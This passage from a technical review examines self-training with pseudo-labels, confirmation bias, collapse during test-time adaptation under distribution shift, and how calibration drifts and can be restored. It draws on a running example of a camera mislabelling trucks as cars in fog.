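The theorem allows pseudo-labels from a model trained on other data, so its guarantee can still apply after a change such as fog. But the condition on ā applies to each class separately. In the foggy batch, all four wrong pseudo-labels were on trucks. If the 40 images that passed the threshold included ten trucks, 40% of the truck labels were wrong, and the theorem would not apply even though 90% of all the pseudo-labels were correct. The theorem also covers only one round of training, with a fixed labelling model and a fixed distribution, whereas the camera's labelling model changes after every batch. Theory for gradually changing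 data needs further assumptions about how much the data change between rounds.

### Confirmation bias

A network can memorize the wrong labels instead of making its answers agree between neighbours. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) calls this overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels "confirmation bias". The network becomes more confident in its mistakes and then becomes harder to correct.

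In one experiment, a network was trained on CIFAR-10 with 500 labelled images. After a short warm-up on those images, it used its own class probabilities as labels for the rest, without a threshold, and refreshed them after each pass through the data. Its error was 52.4%. Training on the 500 labelled images alone gave an error of 43.6%, so the unlabelled images probably made the network worse, although the labelled-only run used somewhat stronger augmentation and different test images.

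Two changes helped. The first was mixup, which discourages extreme confidence by training on blends of two images and their labels. It reduced the error to 32.1%. The second was to require at least 16 labelled images in each batch of 100, where random sampling gave only about one. This reduced the error to 35.1% without mixup and to 13.7% with it. With 4,000 labels, both changes together reduced the error only from 11.4% to 6.9%. The benefit also depended on the network. Even with both changes, a different design had an error of 29.5% until Arazo and colleagues added further regularization.

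*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) finds the same pattern with FlexMatch, whose confirmation bias grew as labels became scarcer. Extra pseudo-labels from another source helped most early in training, before the network had trained much on its own errors. The camera's source model has the advantage of having learned from many true labels before deployment. But its batches in deployment contain no labelled images, so nothing counteracts the mistakes it makes in the fog.

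### One shifted dataset, without labels

*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) studies a case between semi-supervised learning and adapting to a stream. As with Tent, a trained classifier adapts to one fixed new domain without labels or its original training data, but it can go through the images several times.

Their main measure on ImageNet-C divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network, and averages over 15 types of damage. For ResNet-50, re-estimating the averages in the normalization layers lowered it from 76.7% to 62.2%, and self-training lowered it further to 50.5%. Self-training contributed 11.7 of the 26.2 points, a much larger share than Tent's 3 of 26.5 on CIFAR-10-C. It also lowered the measure for EfficientNet-L2, a far stronger network, from 28.3% to 22.0%. On artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, the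 same network's ordinary error, not divided by AlexNet's, fell from 23.5% to 17.4%.

The best method for ImageNet-C changes the loss on a pseudo-label from −log p to (1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1. The push on the chosen class is then p^q(1 − p) instead of 1 − p, so uncertain predictions count for less. At q = 1, a pseudo-label with a confidence of 0.2 gives a push of 0.16 instead of 0.80. This works much like a soft threshold and makes a hard one unnecessary, as Rusak and colleagues found on four other types of damage:

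| Loss | No threshold | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pseudo-labels | 53.8% | 51.9% | 52.4% |
| Robust loss | 49.7% | 49.9% | 51.8% |

Without adaptation the figure was 69.5%. Here too, the threshold accounts for at most two points of a much larger gain.

These results depend on stopping training in time. Networks trained with either the robust loss or entropy minimization collapsed after enough passes through the data. Rusak and colleagues chose the learning rate and the number of passes using those four types of damage, for which they had labels, and then used the same settings elsewhere. They also analysed a simplified model with two data points, which predicts that entropy minimization and ordinary pseudo-labels, at standard temperatures, will not shrink all outputs to zero. Real networks collapsed anyway, so that model cannot cover every way self-training fails.

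Even when adaptation succeeded, the expected calibration error on the most severe damage rose from 2.9% to 18.7%, which fits the earlier calculation that pseudo-labels keep pushing confidence upwards. Accuracy on undamaged ImageNet photographs also fell, from 74.2% to 69.8% with the robust loss and to 68.0% with entropy minimization. A camera that adapted to fog in this way would probably be somewhat less accurate on the next clear day.

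Some changes in the data were too large for self-training to help. On infographics, it raised EfficientNet-L2's error from 77.9% to 94.3%. Rusak and colleagues suspect poor pseudo-labels, since the initial error was so high. Yet ResNet-50's error on the same images fell from 89.6% to 85.1%. ResNet-50 also re-estimated its normalization averages, which EfficientNet-L2 did not, so its pseudo-labels may have been better than its initial error suggests. On the most severely damaged ImageNet-C images, ResNet-50's error fell from 82.0% to 54.6%. Self-training can therefore reduce error even when the initial error is far above one third, which means that the conditions of Wei and colleagues are sufficient for improvement but not necessary.

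Self-training also helped on tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data, but not on two datasets that mixed several domains. A deployed model's input stream can mix conditions in the same way, and it can also change from one condition to another.

### What the stream leaves out

Choosing the settings also uses labels. *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite* (2026) tries FixMatch with thresholds of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 on each task and keeps the one with the best validation accuracy. Other settings can matter more than the threshold. In FixMatch, raising the optimizer's momentum from 0.9 to 0.99 increased the error from 4.8% to 22.0%. Zhang and colleagues chose settings without labels by combining seven indirect measures of quality. Their choices were on average 2.6 points worse than the best available setting, compared with 8.9 points for a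 random choice. One of the seven measures did worse than chance when used alone.

The order of the images also matters. Arazo and colleagues discourage the network from predicting only one class by comparing its average prediction in each batch with an even split across classes. That works if batches contain a fair mix of classes, but a convoy passing the camera can fill a whole batch with trucks. Anchoring the network to the source model can replace some of what labels provide, but it cannot provide correct labels for new conditions.

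| Semi-supervised learning supplies | What this does | On a deployment stream |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in every step | Counteract wrong pseudo-labels throughout training | Usually none |
| One fixed distribution | Keeps the labelled examples relevant to the unlabelled ones | Conditions change, often without warning |
| Shuffled batches | Give each update a fair mix of classes and conditions | Neighbouring inputs resemble each other |
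| A validation set | Lets developers choose the threshold, learning rate and number of steps | No labelled data from the current conditions |
| A point at which training stops | Lets developers end the run before collapse and test the result | Updates continue while people rely on the model |

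## How errors feed back and why the direction of drift can be predicted

Once the camera's model has trained on the four foggy trucks labelled as cars, a truck that it would have recognized by a narrow margin may be classified as a car in the next batch. The model also assigns higher confidence to trucks it already classified as cars, so some that fell short of the 0.9 threshold now pass. The next update therefore includes more trucks labelled as cars.

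The direction of drift depends on which kind of mistake is more common. Trucks mislabelled as cars move the boundary between the classes towards the trucks, while correctly labelled trucks and cars mislabelled as trucks push it back. If the camera mislabelled four trucks as cars and four cars as trucks, the two sets of errors would roughly cancel. With four mislabelled trucks and no mislabelled cars, the boundary keeps moving towards the trucks.

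### Two clusters on a line

*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) reduces this loop to a problem simple enough to solve. Each input is a single number from one of two classes, each with a bell-shaped distribution. For the camera, the number might be an object's apparent length, with cars centred at μ₀ and trucks at μ₁. The classifier stores an estimate of each class's centre and spread, initially correct, and assigns each input to the class under which that input is more likely.

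When inputs get the label "car", the classifier moves its car centre a little towards their average:

new centre = (1 − α) · old centre + α · (average of the inputs labelled "car")

The step size α is between 0 and 1. The truck centre moves the same way, and a centre does not move if no input gets its label.

Let ε be the share of "car" labels that belong to trucks, which is one minus the precision of that label. In this model all mistakes run in this direction. If the mislabelled trucks are on average like other trucks, the inputs labelled "car" have an average of (1 − ε)μ₀ + εμ₁. Let d be the distance from the estimated car centre to the true truck centre, and p₀ the true share of cars. The theorem states that

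dₜ − dₜ₋₁ ≤ α · p₀ · (|μ₀ − μ₁| − dₜ₋₁/(1 − εₜ))

with equality as long as the car centre has not passed the truck centre. The right-hand side is negative, and the car centre moves towards the trucks, whenever d is greater than (1 − ε)|μ₀ − μ₁|.

With μ₀ = 0, μ₁ = 2, equal numbers of cars and trucks, α = 0.05 and a constant ε of 0.1, the first batch shortens the distance from 2 to 1.994. The movement slows as the distance shrinks, and it stops at 1.8, which is 90% of the original distance. The centre completes half of this 0.2 shift in about 25 batches and 94% of it in 100. The final distance does not depend on α, so a smaller α would only slow the drift. The drift is bounded, and the classifier ends up labelling 56% of vehicles as cars when the true share is 50%.

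A rising error rate can remove the bound. Let m be the fraction of the original distance that the centre has lost. By the theorem, m moves towards ε, closing a fraction αp₀/(1 − ε) of the gap with each batch. If ε is constant, m converges to it. But if each movement of the centre causes new mistakes that keep ε 0.05 above m, then after about 260 batches m reaches 0.45 and ε reaches 0.5, its maximum when half the inputs are trucks. Every input is then labelled "car", so the truck centre gets no more updates and the classifier cannot recover without a reset. The car centre continues to 1, the average of all the traffic.

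Hoang and colleagues call a model collapsed when a class that still occurs vanishes from its predictions. They prove that in their model this happens exactly when ε rises to p₁, the true share of the other class. They also give a condition for collapse: for long enough, ε must exceed the fraction of the distance already lost, or

p₁ ≥ εₜ > 1 − dₜ₋₁/|μ₀ − μ₁|

This inequality is not sufficient by itself. It holds at every step of the example with a constant ε of 0.1, yet the trucks survive. Hoang and colleagues also require the error rate to keep climbing until it reaches p₁.

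The ceiling p₁ is low for a rare class. The table shows how many trucks the classifier loses at different error rates, depending on how common trucks are.

| Wrong among "car" labels, ε | Resting distance | Trucks lost if half the traffic is trucks | Trucks lost if a tenth is trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 47% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 11% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 70% | 43% | – |
| 0.50 | 50% | 100% | – |

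If only a tenth of the traffic is trucks, the camera can label every truck "car" and 90% of its "car" labels will still be correct. The car centre has barely moved by then, so neither the overall precision nor the size of the drift would reveal that the camera is missing every truck.

### What the model simplifies

The error rate is an input to the model, which gives the centre's position for any sequence of errors but no reason why the errors should rise. In their simulation, Hoang and colleagues introduced errors artificially. They drew 6,000 inputs from clusters centred at 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and released them in batches of ten. At each step they changed a random 10% of the correct "truck" labels to "car". The error rate rose and the two clusters merged into one, whereas the same classifier without the changed labels stayed accurate.

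That result is consistent with the bounded example. These clusters overlap, so even the best classifier mislabels 16% of each class. The changed labels initially raised the share of "car" labels that were wrong to about 22%, and nothing kept it at that level.

A more serious simplification is that the formula treats mislabelled trucks as average trucks. A real classifier mislabels the trucks nearest the boundary. With the boundary at 1, the trucks on the car side average 0.47, well below the truck centre of 2. The formula puts the average of all inputs labelled "car" at 0.32, but the exact value is −0.17, slightly further from the trucks than the true car centre. This drift therefore starts with the random changes, which relabel typical trucks from the middle of their cluster, and not with ordinary confusion at the boundary. The model also has no confidence threshold, and its true distributions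 never change.

Takahashi (2022), in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, studied a case where the mistakes come from the classifier itself. A linear classifier learns from a small labelled set to separate two clusters in many dimensions, then trains repeatedly on its own labels for fresh inputs from the same distribution. When the classes were equally common, many small updates brought it close to the accuracy it would have had with true labels. The calculation uses a technique from statistical physics that has not been fully proved for this case, but simulations matched its predictions.

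When one class was more common, self-training still improved on the first classifier but ended clearly behind training with true labels. The dividing line kept turning towards the best angle, but its offset, which sets how much of the input space each class gets, went wrong. Holding the offset at its initial value and moving gradually from soft labels (the model's probabilities) to hard ones nearly closed the gap with true-label training. A confidence threshold helped most when there were few rounds of training and made little difference over many.

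Takahashi chose the threshold and the other settings to minimize the true error, which an operator cannot do without labels. Still, the result shows that a model can learn from its own labels for many rounds without collapsing if the classes are balanced, the distribution is stable and the updates are small.

### The skew before the first update

Distribution shift can cause the one-sided mistakes that the two-cluster model assumes. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, counted a network's predictions before and after entropy minimization on four kinds of new data. Two of the tests used ImageNet-C. In the other two, a network trained on tissue images from one hospital had to tell normal tissue from tumours in images from another.

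| New data | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |
| Moderate noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |

Before adaptation, the source model labelled a quarter of the foggy images as geysers. Entropy minimization extended that label to almost all of them. On the data from hospital 5, entropy minimization made the model stop predicting "tumour".

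These shares give a minimum number of wrong labels. At hospital 5, 85.0% of the images were labelled "normal" but only 49.6% were normal, so at least 35.4 of every 100 images were tumours labelled "normal". That is 42% of the "normal" labels and 70% of all the tumours. In the fog, at least 99% of the "geyser" labels were wrong before the first update.

Nielen and colleagues argue that entropy minimization amplifies this skew, but at hospital 4 the skew shrank. The skew seems to grow only if it starts out large, and four cases are too few to establish how large. The starting figure for hospital 4 may also be too high. The paper's appendix reports that the network's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) was 92.2% there, which would be impossible if it had labelled more than about 58% of the images as normal.

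In the proposed mechanism, one part of a network turns an image into a list of features, and the other draws fixed boundaries between classes in the space of those features. On familiar data, each class forms a compact cluster on its own side of the boundaries. A distribution shift moves the clusters but not the boundaries, so some images of one class can end up among those of another. For example, Nielen and colleagues suggest that fog makes many images look somewhat like a geyser.

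Entropy minimization then changes the features so that every prediction becomes more certain. Images with similar features get similar updates, so they move together. If most tumours lie among the normal images, the group moves further from the decision boundary and draws in images near its edge. Predictions for the next batch are then more skewed toward normal.

In the theorem of Wei and colleagues, the same dependence on neighbours lets correct labels override wrong ones, provided that fewer than a third of the labels in each class are wrong. At least 70% of the tumours had the wrong label at hospital 5, where the model collapsed, and at least 26% at hospital 4, where it did not. Both outcomes fit the theorem, although it covers a different training objective and two cases cannot establish a limit.

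These runs used no confidence threshold. According to Nielen and colleagues, a threshold helps because predictions are least certain for images near a boundary, and after such a shift many of those images have crossed over from the other class. Leaving them out removes many wrong labels and opens a gap between the two groups. But a threshold cannot exclude mislabelled images that have moved well past the boundary.

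Nielen and colleagues also dispute the idea that a few images with very large gradients cause the collapse. They ranked images by the size of their gradient in the source model and adapted the network to different parts of this ranking. The outcome was about the same whichever part they used, both where the model collapsed and where it improved. They conclude that large gradients are a symptom of the collapse. However, they measured gradients only before any update, so images whose gradients grew later could still have done harm.

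### The same drift in vision–language models

Vision–language models such as CLIP classify an image by comparing its features with those of a written description of each class. *CAMA* (Kang and Guo, 2026) finds that damaging images makes their features more alike. The average cosine similarity between the features of two CIFAR-10 images rose from 0.79 for undamaged images to 0.92 under heavy noise. When all the features point in nearly the same direction, the class whose description lies closest to that direction scores higher relative to all the others.

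They prove that if every image in a batch has the same top class, the average probability of that class is at least exp(−L), where L is the average entropy. An average entropy of 0.5 guarantees an average probability of at least about 61%, and 0.1 guarantees about 90%. A batch whose images all have the same top class has in effect already collapsed, so the proof covers only the last stage, in which the model becomes more certain of that class. The evidence for how the batch reaches that stage is experimental.

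Kang and Guo ran Tent on seven vision–language models with 15 types of damage to CIFAR-10 images, and six of the models collapsed on at least one type. When a model collapsed, its most common prediction made up 61% to 96% of its predictions on average, depending on the model, although each class made up only 10% of the images. In the cases where CLIP collapsed, its accuracy was 23.1%, compared with 43.7% without updates.

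Confidence also drifts predictably upwards. *ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tracked a network's logits while Tent adapted it to images with artificial snow. The logits grew rapidly in overall size and pointed increasingly towards a single class. Growth in size alone acts like a lower temperature, raising confidence without changing any answer.

*ZeroSiam* also objects to thresholds in general. If a model gives the same confident answer to every input, its predictions have almost no entropy, whichever inputs the filter lets through. Filtering can slow the model's drift toward that state, but it remains a minimum of the objective.

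### Giving each predicted class equal weight

If the skew drives the drift, reducing the influence of over-predicted classes should stop it. Nielen and colleagues divide each image's entropy loss by K · P̂(ŷ), where K is the number of classes and P̂(ŷ) is the recent share of predictions that went to the image's top class. The software estimates this share with a moving average that starts at 1/K for every class and gives each new batch a weight of one tenth.

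At hospital 5, where 85% of the predictions were "normal", each image labelled "normal" would get a weight of 0.59 and each image labelled "tumour" a weight of 3.33, so the two groups would contribute equally to the loss. Among the foggy images, one labelled "geyser" would count about 1/250 as much as one from a class with an ordinary 0.1% share.

On the tissue images, averaged over all pairs of hospitals, this raised the balanced accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 87.4% to 96.5%. Tent reached 87.9%, because its gains at some hospitals offset collapses to about 50% at others. With reweighting, no pair of hospitals collapsed. The results on ImageNet-C depended on the order of the images:

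| Order of the stream | Network | No updates | Tent | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | ResNet-50 | 31.4% | 32.2% | 48.8% |
| Shuffled | Vision transformer | 39.8% | 51.9% | 64.4% |
| One class dominates each batch | ResNet-50 | 31.4% | 30.3% | 38.2% |
| One class dominates each batch | Vision transformer | 39.8% | 53.0% | 42.2% |

A moving average that changes ten times more slowly raised the last two reweighted results to 46.8% and 56.2%. It is less affected by a convoy of trucks, but it also adjusts more slowly to a new skew.

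The method assumes that the classes are equally common. ImageNet-C satisfies this over a whole stream, and the tissue images in the table above nearly do, but images from a screening clinic would not. If 90% of the clinic's patients are healthy and the model correctly labels 90% of the images as normal, each "tumour" prediction gets nine times the weight of a "normal" one, even though the imbalance is real and needs no correction. An operator who sees one class growing in the predictions cannot tell from the class shares alone whether the model is drifting or the incoming data has changed.

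The gain in accuracy also overstates how much the tissue model learned. Before any update, the model already scored a random tumour image above a random normal image 97.0% of the time, and reweighting raised this to 98.8%. So most of the original loss in accuracy came from a misplaced decision boundary. Tent raised balanced accuracy by half a point but lowered the share of pairs ranked correctly from 97.0% to 93.9%.

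Kang and Guo try to avoid the assumption by estimating the class shares before adapting. They base the estimate on how the source model ranks the classes in the first few batches, because the damage distorts the ranks less than the probabilities. Their method then pulls the average prediction towards the estimated shares. On CIFAR-10-C, CLIP reached 79.5% this way and 79.6% with the true shares, but only 68.0% when the estimate was the average of the model's own probabilities. However, the classes in that benchmark are equally common, and the method deliberately moves the estimated shares closer together, so these results do not show that it would work with rare classes.

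### What an operator can forecast

An operator who roughly knows the true class shares can find out which classes the source model predicts too often by running it once over the new inputs without updating it. If the skew is large, those classes are the most likely to grow. A class needs a large share of the predictions to take over, but it can be rare in the data, as the geyser class was.

Self-training will raise a model's confidence whether or not its accuracy improves, and the source model's features indicate which classes will merge. Hoang and colleagues ran RoTTA, an adaptation method, through CIFAR-10-C 20 times. The collapsed network labelled almost every animal "deer" and most vehicles "airplane". The classes that merged tended to have similar features in the source model, so a camera's model is more likely to start labelling trucks as cars than as pedestrians. Rare classes are most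 at risk, since a small share of wrong labels elsewhere is enough to absorb them.

The timing of the drift is much harder to predict. In the same experiments, where neighbouring images tended to share a class, EATA was already worse than the source model on its first pass through CIFAR-10-C, with an error of 81.6% compared with 43.5%. On ImageNet-C, its error was 60.4% on the first pass and 59.3% on the second, far better than the source model's 82.0%, so a two-pass test would have looked successful. Its error then rose with every pass, exceeded the source model's on the sixth and reached 99.0% on the twentieth.

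The share of correct labels does not determine whether accuracy improves at first. *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) reports that Tent raised accuracy on held-out images by 12.4 points when it adapted to all the available images, and by 10.5 points when it adapted only to those that the source model had misclassified. Updates to shared features can evidently help other images even when the predicted labels behind them are wrong, at least over the experiment's 1,000 steps.

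Even operators who have labels can miss a late collapse if they rely on a running average of accuracy. If a model is right on 80% of the first 9,000 images and 10% of the next 1,000, its average is still 73%. For this reason, Nielen and colleagues tested the medical models in their final state, on images not used in the updates.

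## What the threshold assumes about calibration

A running average can hide a late collapse in accuracy, and an average over all accepted predictions can hide a group of inputs whose pseudo-labels are mostly wrong.

Suppose the camera uses a threshold of 0.95 and accepts 1,000 images, each with confidence 0.96. Of these, 950 are daytime images with an error rate of 1%, and 50 are night images with an error rate of 60%. The expected number of wrong labels is 9.5 + 30 = 39.5, or about 4%, which is within the 5% limit that the threshold seems to set. The model looks almost perfectly calibrated on these images, with an average confidence of 96% and an accuracy of 96.05%. Yet for night images it trains on 30 wrong labels and 20 right ones. By the earlier calculation for two classes, true labels would push its predictions at night by an average of 0.40 − 0.96 = −0.56, whereas the pseudo-labels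 push them by 1 − 0.96 = +0.04.

Self-training therefore needs predictions above the threshold to have high precision on current data, in every class or group. The precision required depends on the method. The theorem of Wei and colleagues, for example, requires fewer than a third of the labels in each class to be wrong.

Calibration only partly meets this need. If a model is calibrated, the precision of its predictions above τ equals their average confidence, which is at least τ. This holds for the accepted predictions as a whole, but precision can be much lower within a small group, as the night images show. Calibration is also not strictly necessary. A model that is right 99% of the time at a confidence of 0.95 is miscalibrated, but those predictions still make excellent pseudo-labels.

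A low expected calibration error (ECE) guarantees even less. If a share s of the predictions passes the threshold τ, and τ lies on the edge of a bin, the gap between their average confidence and their precision can be as large as ECE/s. With an ECE of 0.03 and a tenth of the predictions passing, the gap can reach 0.30, so the accepted predictions could have an average confidence of 0.97 and a precision of 0.67.

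### Temperature and ranking

A fixed threshold can fail because the scale of the model's confidence has changed, which is simple to fix. It can also fail because confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, and that problem has no simple fix.

In the FreeMatch example, more inputs passed a fixed threshold as the model's confidence rose, even though its answers stayed the same. With two classes, if training has doubled every logit, dividing the logits by two restores the old selection exactly.

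With more than two classes the repair is only approximate, since temperature can also change how inputs rank by confidence. For example, one prediction might have a single non-negligible alternative class, with a logit 2 below the top one, while another has ten alternatives, each 4.2 below. Their confidences are 0.88 and 0.87. Doubling the logits raises these to 0.982 and 0.998, so the second prediction now has the higher confidence.

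Rescaling cannot fix a confidence score that ranks answers badly. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, 2026) gives an extreme example. Llama 3.2-3B, a small language model, answered 57.6% of 2,000 questions correctly and stated a confidence with each answer. The AUROC of these confidences was 0.510, barely better than chance. Fitting a temperature using the true answers gave T = 17.6, which moved every confidence into the range from 0.44 to 0.56. The ECE fell from 0.170 to 0.047, so the model was fairly well calibrated by the usual measure. But no answer would pass a threshold of 0.9, and a threshold inside that range would select answers only slightly more accurate than the average.

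A good AUROC is not enough either, because it averages over all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, while self-training uses only the most confident answers. Suppose a model gives 90 right answers and ten wrong ones. Eight of the wrong answers have the lowest confidence, and the other two have the highest. The AUROC is 0.8, but a threshold that accepts the top ten answers includes both of those mistakes. Its precision is 80%, compared with 90% for accepting every answer.

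*CAST* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested whether standard calibration improves self-training on tabular data such as medical records, with a tenth of the training examples labelled. Across four datasets and three types of model, temperature scaling changed the final scores by less than 0.001. The experiments used either a fixed threshold of 0.6 or a rule that accepts the most confident 20% of examples first, then 40%, and so on. That rule depends only on how the examples rank by confidence, so temperature should hardly matter. The fixed threshold is probably so low that temperature scaling moved few examples across it. More flexible calibration methods helped in some cases and hurt in others.

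Changing the order did help. Kim and colleagues lowered the confidence of examples that lay in sparse regions, far from the labelled examples of the predicted class. When one model predicted deaths after a heart attack, its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.406 without self-training, 0.422 with ordinary self-training and 0.444 with this correction. The correction uses labelled examples to locate the regions where each class is dense, and those regions may have moved after a distribution shift.

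### Calibration under shift and adaptation

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of how well methods for estimating uncertainty hold up when the data change. *Continual Calibration* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that calibration got worse across several families of models and degrees of shift, even where the models kept part of their accuracy. Those models were frozen, so the change in the data alone made calibration worse.

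A deployed model that updates itself has a second source of miscalibration. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined each source separately, first by running a fixed model through 15 types of image corruption in sequence. The ECE was about 20% on both the first and the last 1,000 images but fluctuated considerably in between, and the relation between confidence and accuracy looked markedly different at the end. A temperature fitted to the first images would therefore not have suited the last.

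They then held the data fixed and let the model change. While Tent adapted a network to CIFAR-10 images with one type of noise, the calibration error rose steadily to about three times its initial value. The distribution did not shift again, so the updates caused the rise. Rusak and colleagues had found a similar rise even where adaptation succeeded. A threshold that suits the model at first can therefore become unsuitable even if the incoming data does not change.

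### Language models that keep training

Language models can lose calibration during further training even when all the labels are correct. Shihab and colleagues fine-tuned five models on sequences of tasks, mostly multiple-choice questions and text classification. For each task, they set a probability cutoff that the correct answer should pass on 90% of questions. The share of questions on which the correct answer passes is called coverage. Coverage differs from precision above a threshold because several answers to one question can pass, but it also depends on a cutoff fitted to an earlier version of the model.

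In the most pronounced case, Llama-3 8B's coverage fell from 92% to 61% over five tasks, while its accuracy stayed within three points of where it started. Across the classification experiments, the models lost on average about 3.4 times as much coverage as accuracy. In one set of runs, the change in the distribution of answer probabilities explained 89% of the variation in coverage, while the change in accuracy explained only 18%.

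Some of this contrast is less striking because accuracy had almost no room to fall. Fine-tuning a smaller model on an unrelated sentiment task reduced its coverage on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 87% to 34%, while its accuracy changed by two points. Its accuracy before fine-tuning was 30%, about what guessing would give on a three-way choice.

Methods designed to preserve accuracy did not protect coverage. Ten of them lost between 22 and 30 points of coverage on the hardest sequence. One rehearsed 5% of the earlier training examples and lost only 1.7 points of accuracy, but 22.8 points of coverage. Refitting the cutoff on labelled examples worked much better:

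| Cutoff used after fine-tuning Llama-3 8B | Coverage lost (points) |
|---|---|
| Original cutoff | 33.1 |
| One cutoff, refitted on the latest task only | 12.8 |
| New temperature for each task | 11.4 |
| One cutoff, refitted on all tasks together | 5.6 |
| Separate cutoff for each task, refitted on 200 examples | 1.8 |

Shihab and colleagues prove that a shared cutoff guarantees 90% coverage on the mixture of tasks, but that coverage on any one task can be lower by as much as that task's distribution differs from the mixture. The night images have the same problem. They are 5% of what the camera accepts, so they barely affect a threshold fitted to all the images.

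However, the model's confidence may no longer be useful even when coverage is restored. The theorem behind the last row of the table holds for any model, even one that guesses, because a lower cutoff can always let in more answers. Self-training needs a single correct answer above the threshold, and refitting cannot supply one if the ranking has failed.

The ranking can change during fine-tuning too. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compares 12 ways of computing a language model's confidence, on six models and three datasets. It uses the prediction rejection ratio to measure how well low confidence picks out poor outputs. The ratio fell by as much as 0.290 from one pass through the training data to the next, and the best of the 12 scores could change from pass to pass. A confidence score that a developer picks before training may therefore be the wrong one for later rounds.

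Gentler training reduces the damage to calibration but doesn't remove it. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) measures stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness. In one setting, ordinary fine-tuning worsened this score by 14.7 points, while a method that adjusts the learning rate to the loss worsened it by 9.1.

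### When to recalibrate

If each round of self-improvement disturbs calibration, a developer could correct it before the first round, after every round or after the last. *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared these three options using two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In each round, the model wrote feedback on its own answer and then revised the answer. A small auxiliary network predicted the temperature used to correct calibration.

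In Huang and colleagues' experiments, calibration error tended to rise over rounds of self-improvement without any correction, and high-confidence answers were less accurate by the fifth round than in the first. The paper is contradictory about when to calibrate. According to the abstract, calibrating in every round works best, but in the results section and conclusion, calibrating once at the end gives the lowest error. Calibrating the weaker model only at the start left it with much higher error than self-improvement without calibration. Huang and colleagues suggest that the later revisions shifted the distribution of confidence and undid the correction.

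These were rounds of prompting, and the model's parameters stayed the same throughout. In self-training, the order also matters because the confidence figures determine which pseudo-labels enter training. A correction after the last round can give users better calibrated figures, but it can't change which pseudo-labels were already used. To improve that selection, the correction has to come before each update and suit the current model and data.

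### Training without uncertain examples

Filtering can damage confidence even if every label that passes is correct. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to teach Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, to state useful confidence figures. The model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions and answered 57.2% of them correctly.

For each of 2,000 training questions, Cacioli sampled ten answers, counted how many were correct, and converted this count into a target confidence, from 5% for no correct answers to 95% for ten. The preregistered plan was to train only on questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching the model falsehoods. Nearly all the targets for the 1,107 remaining questions were high, so the model could fit them by stating 95% every time. On new questions, the AUROC of its confidence fell from 0.554 to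 0.509, and its accuracy fell by 7.6 points.

Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, including those with wrong answers. The AUROC rose to 0.774. Shuffling the same targets among the questions gave an AUROC of 0.501, so the improvement came from matching each question with its own target. Accuracy again fell, by 7.5 points. This experiment was not part of the registered plan and still needs replication.

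The ranking improved, but the model's confidence was not well calibrated. The model now gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%, and the answers at 95% were right 77.1% of the time. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, nearly one in four accepted labels would be wrong.

Cacioli's filter selected examples by correctness rather than confidence, using true answers that a deployed model does not have. But a confidence threshold also narrows the range of training examples, because it excludes inputs on which the model is unsure. Even if all the remaining pseudo-labels are right in one round, training on them can leave the model less able to tell which pseudo-labels are right in the next.

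### Recalibrating without labels

Several methods try to correct confidence using only unlabelled data. Each uses another signal in place of the missing labels and assumes that this signal remains reliable on the new inputs.

The simplest choice is to calibrate confidence using the adapting model's own behaviour. Nam and colleagues make several copies of an image's early features, each with a slightly different visual style, and count how often the prediction stays the same. If 18 of 20 altered copies give the original answer, the initial confidence is 0.9. This method reduced calibration error by an average of 13 percentage points compared with conventional methods. However, it is unreliable when the model collapses, because a model that labels every image a car will do so in any style and receive an initial confidence of 1. Nam and colleagues therefore scale the confidence down when the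 predictions suggest collapse, and they acknowledge that calibration cannot repair a collapsed model.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use a second model as the reference. Developers usually train a language model on a large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions. The second stage tends to make the model overconfident, while the earlier version is often better calibrated. The method runs both versions on the same unlabelled questions and chooses the temperature that brings the later version's probabilities closest to the earlier one's.

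The method fits the temperature only on questions where the two models give the same answer. When they disagree, the earlier model's confidence applies to a different answer, and matching it can make the temperature far too high. On a question with k options, if the earlier model gives the later model's answer a probability below 1/k, the best-fitting temperature for that question is infinite.

On the exam questions of the MMLU benchmark, this lowered Gemma-3-12B's calibration error from 23.7% to 8.6%, compared with 9.7% for a temperature fitted to a small labelled set. For Yi-1.5-34B, the labelled version was slightly better, at 8.6% against 9.5%. Answers above each confidence threshold also became more accurate, but a higher temperature would mostly produce that result by letting fewer answers pass. Raising the threshold would have had much the same effect.

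The theory behind the method assumes a perfectly calibrated reference, but moderate errors in the reference mattered little when Luo and colleagues recalibrated GPT-4o on medical questions. References with calibration errors of 9.5%, 7.0% and 4.4% reduced GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2% to 8.0%, 7.8% and 7.0% respectively.

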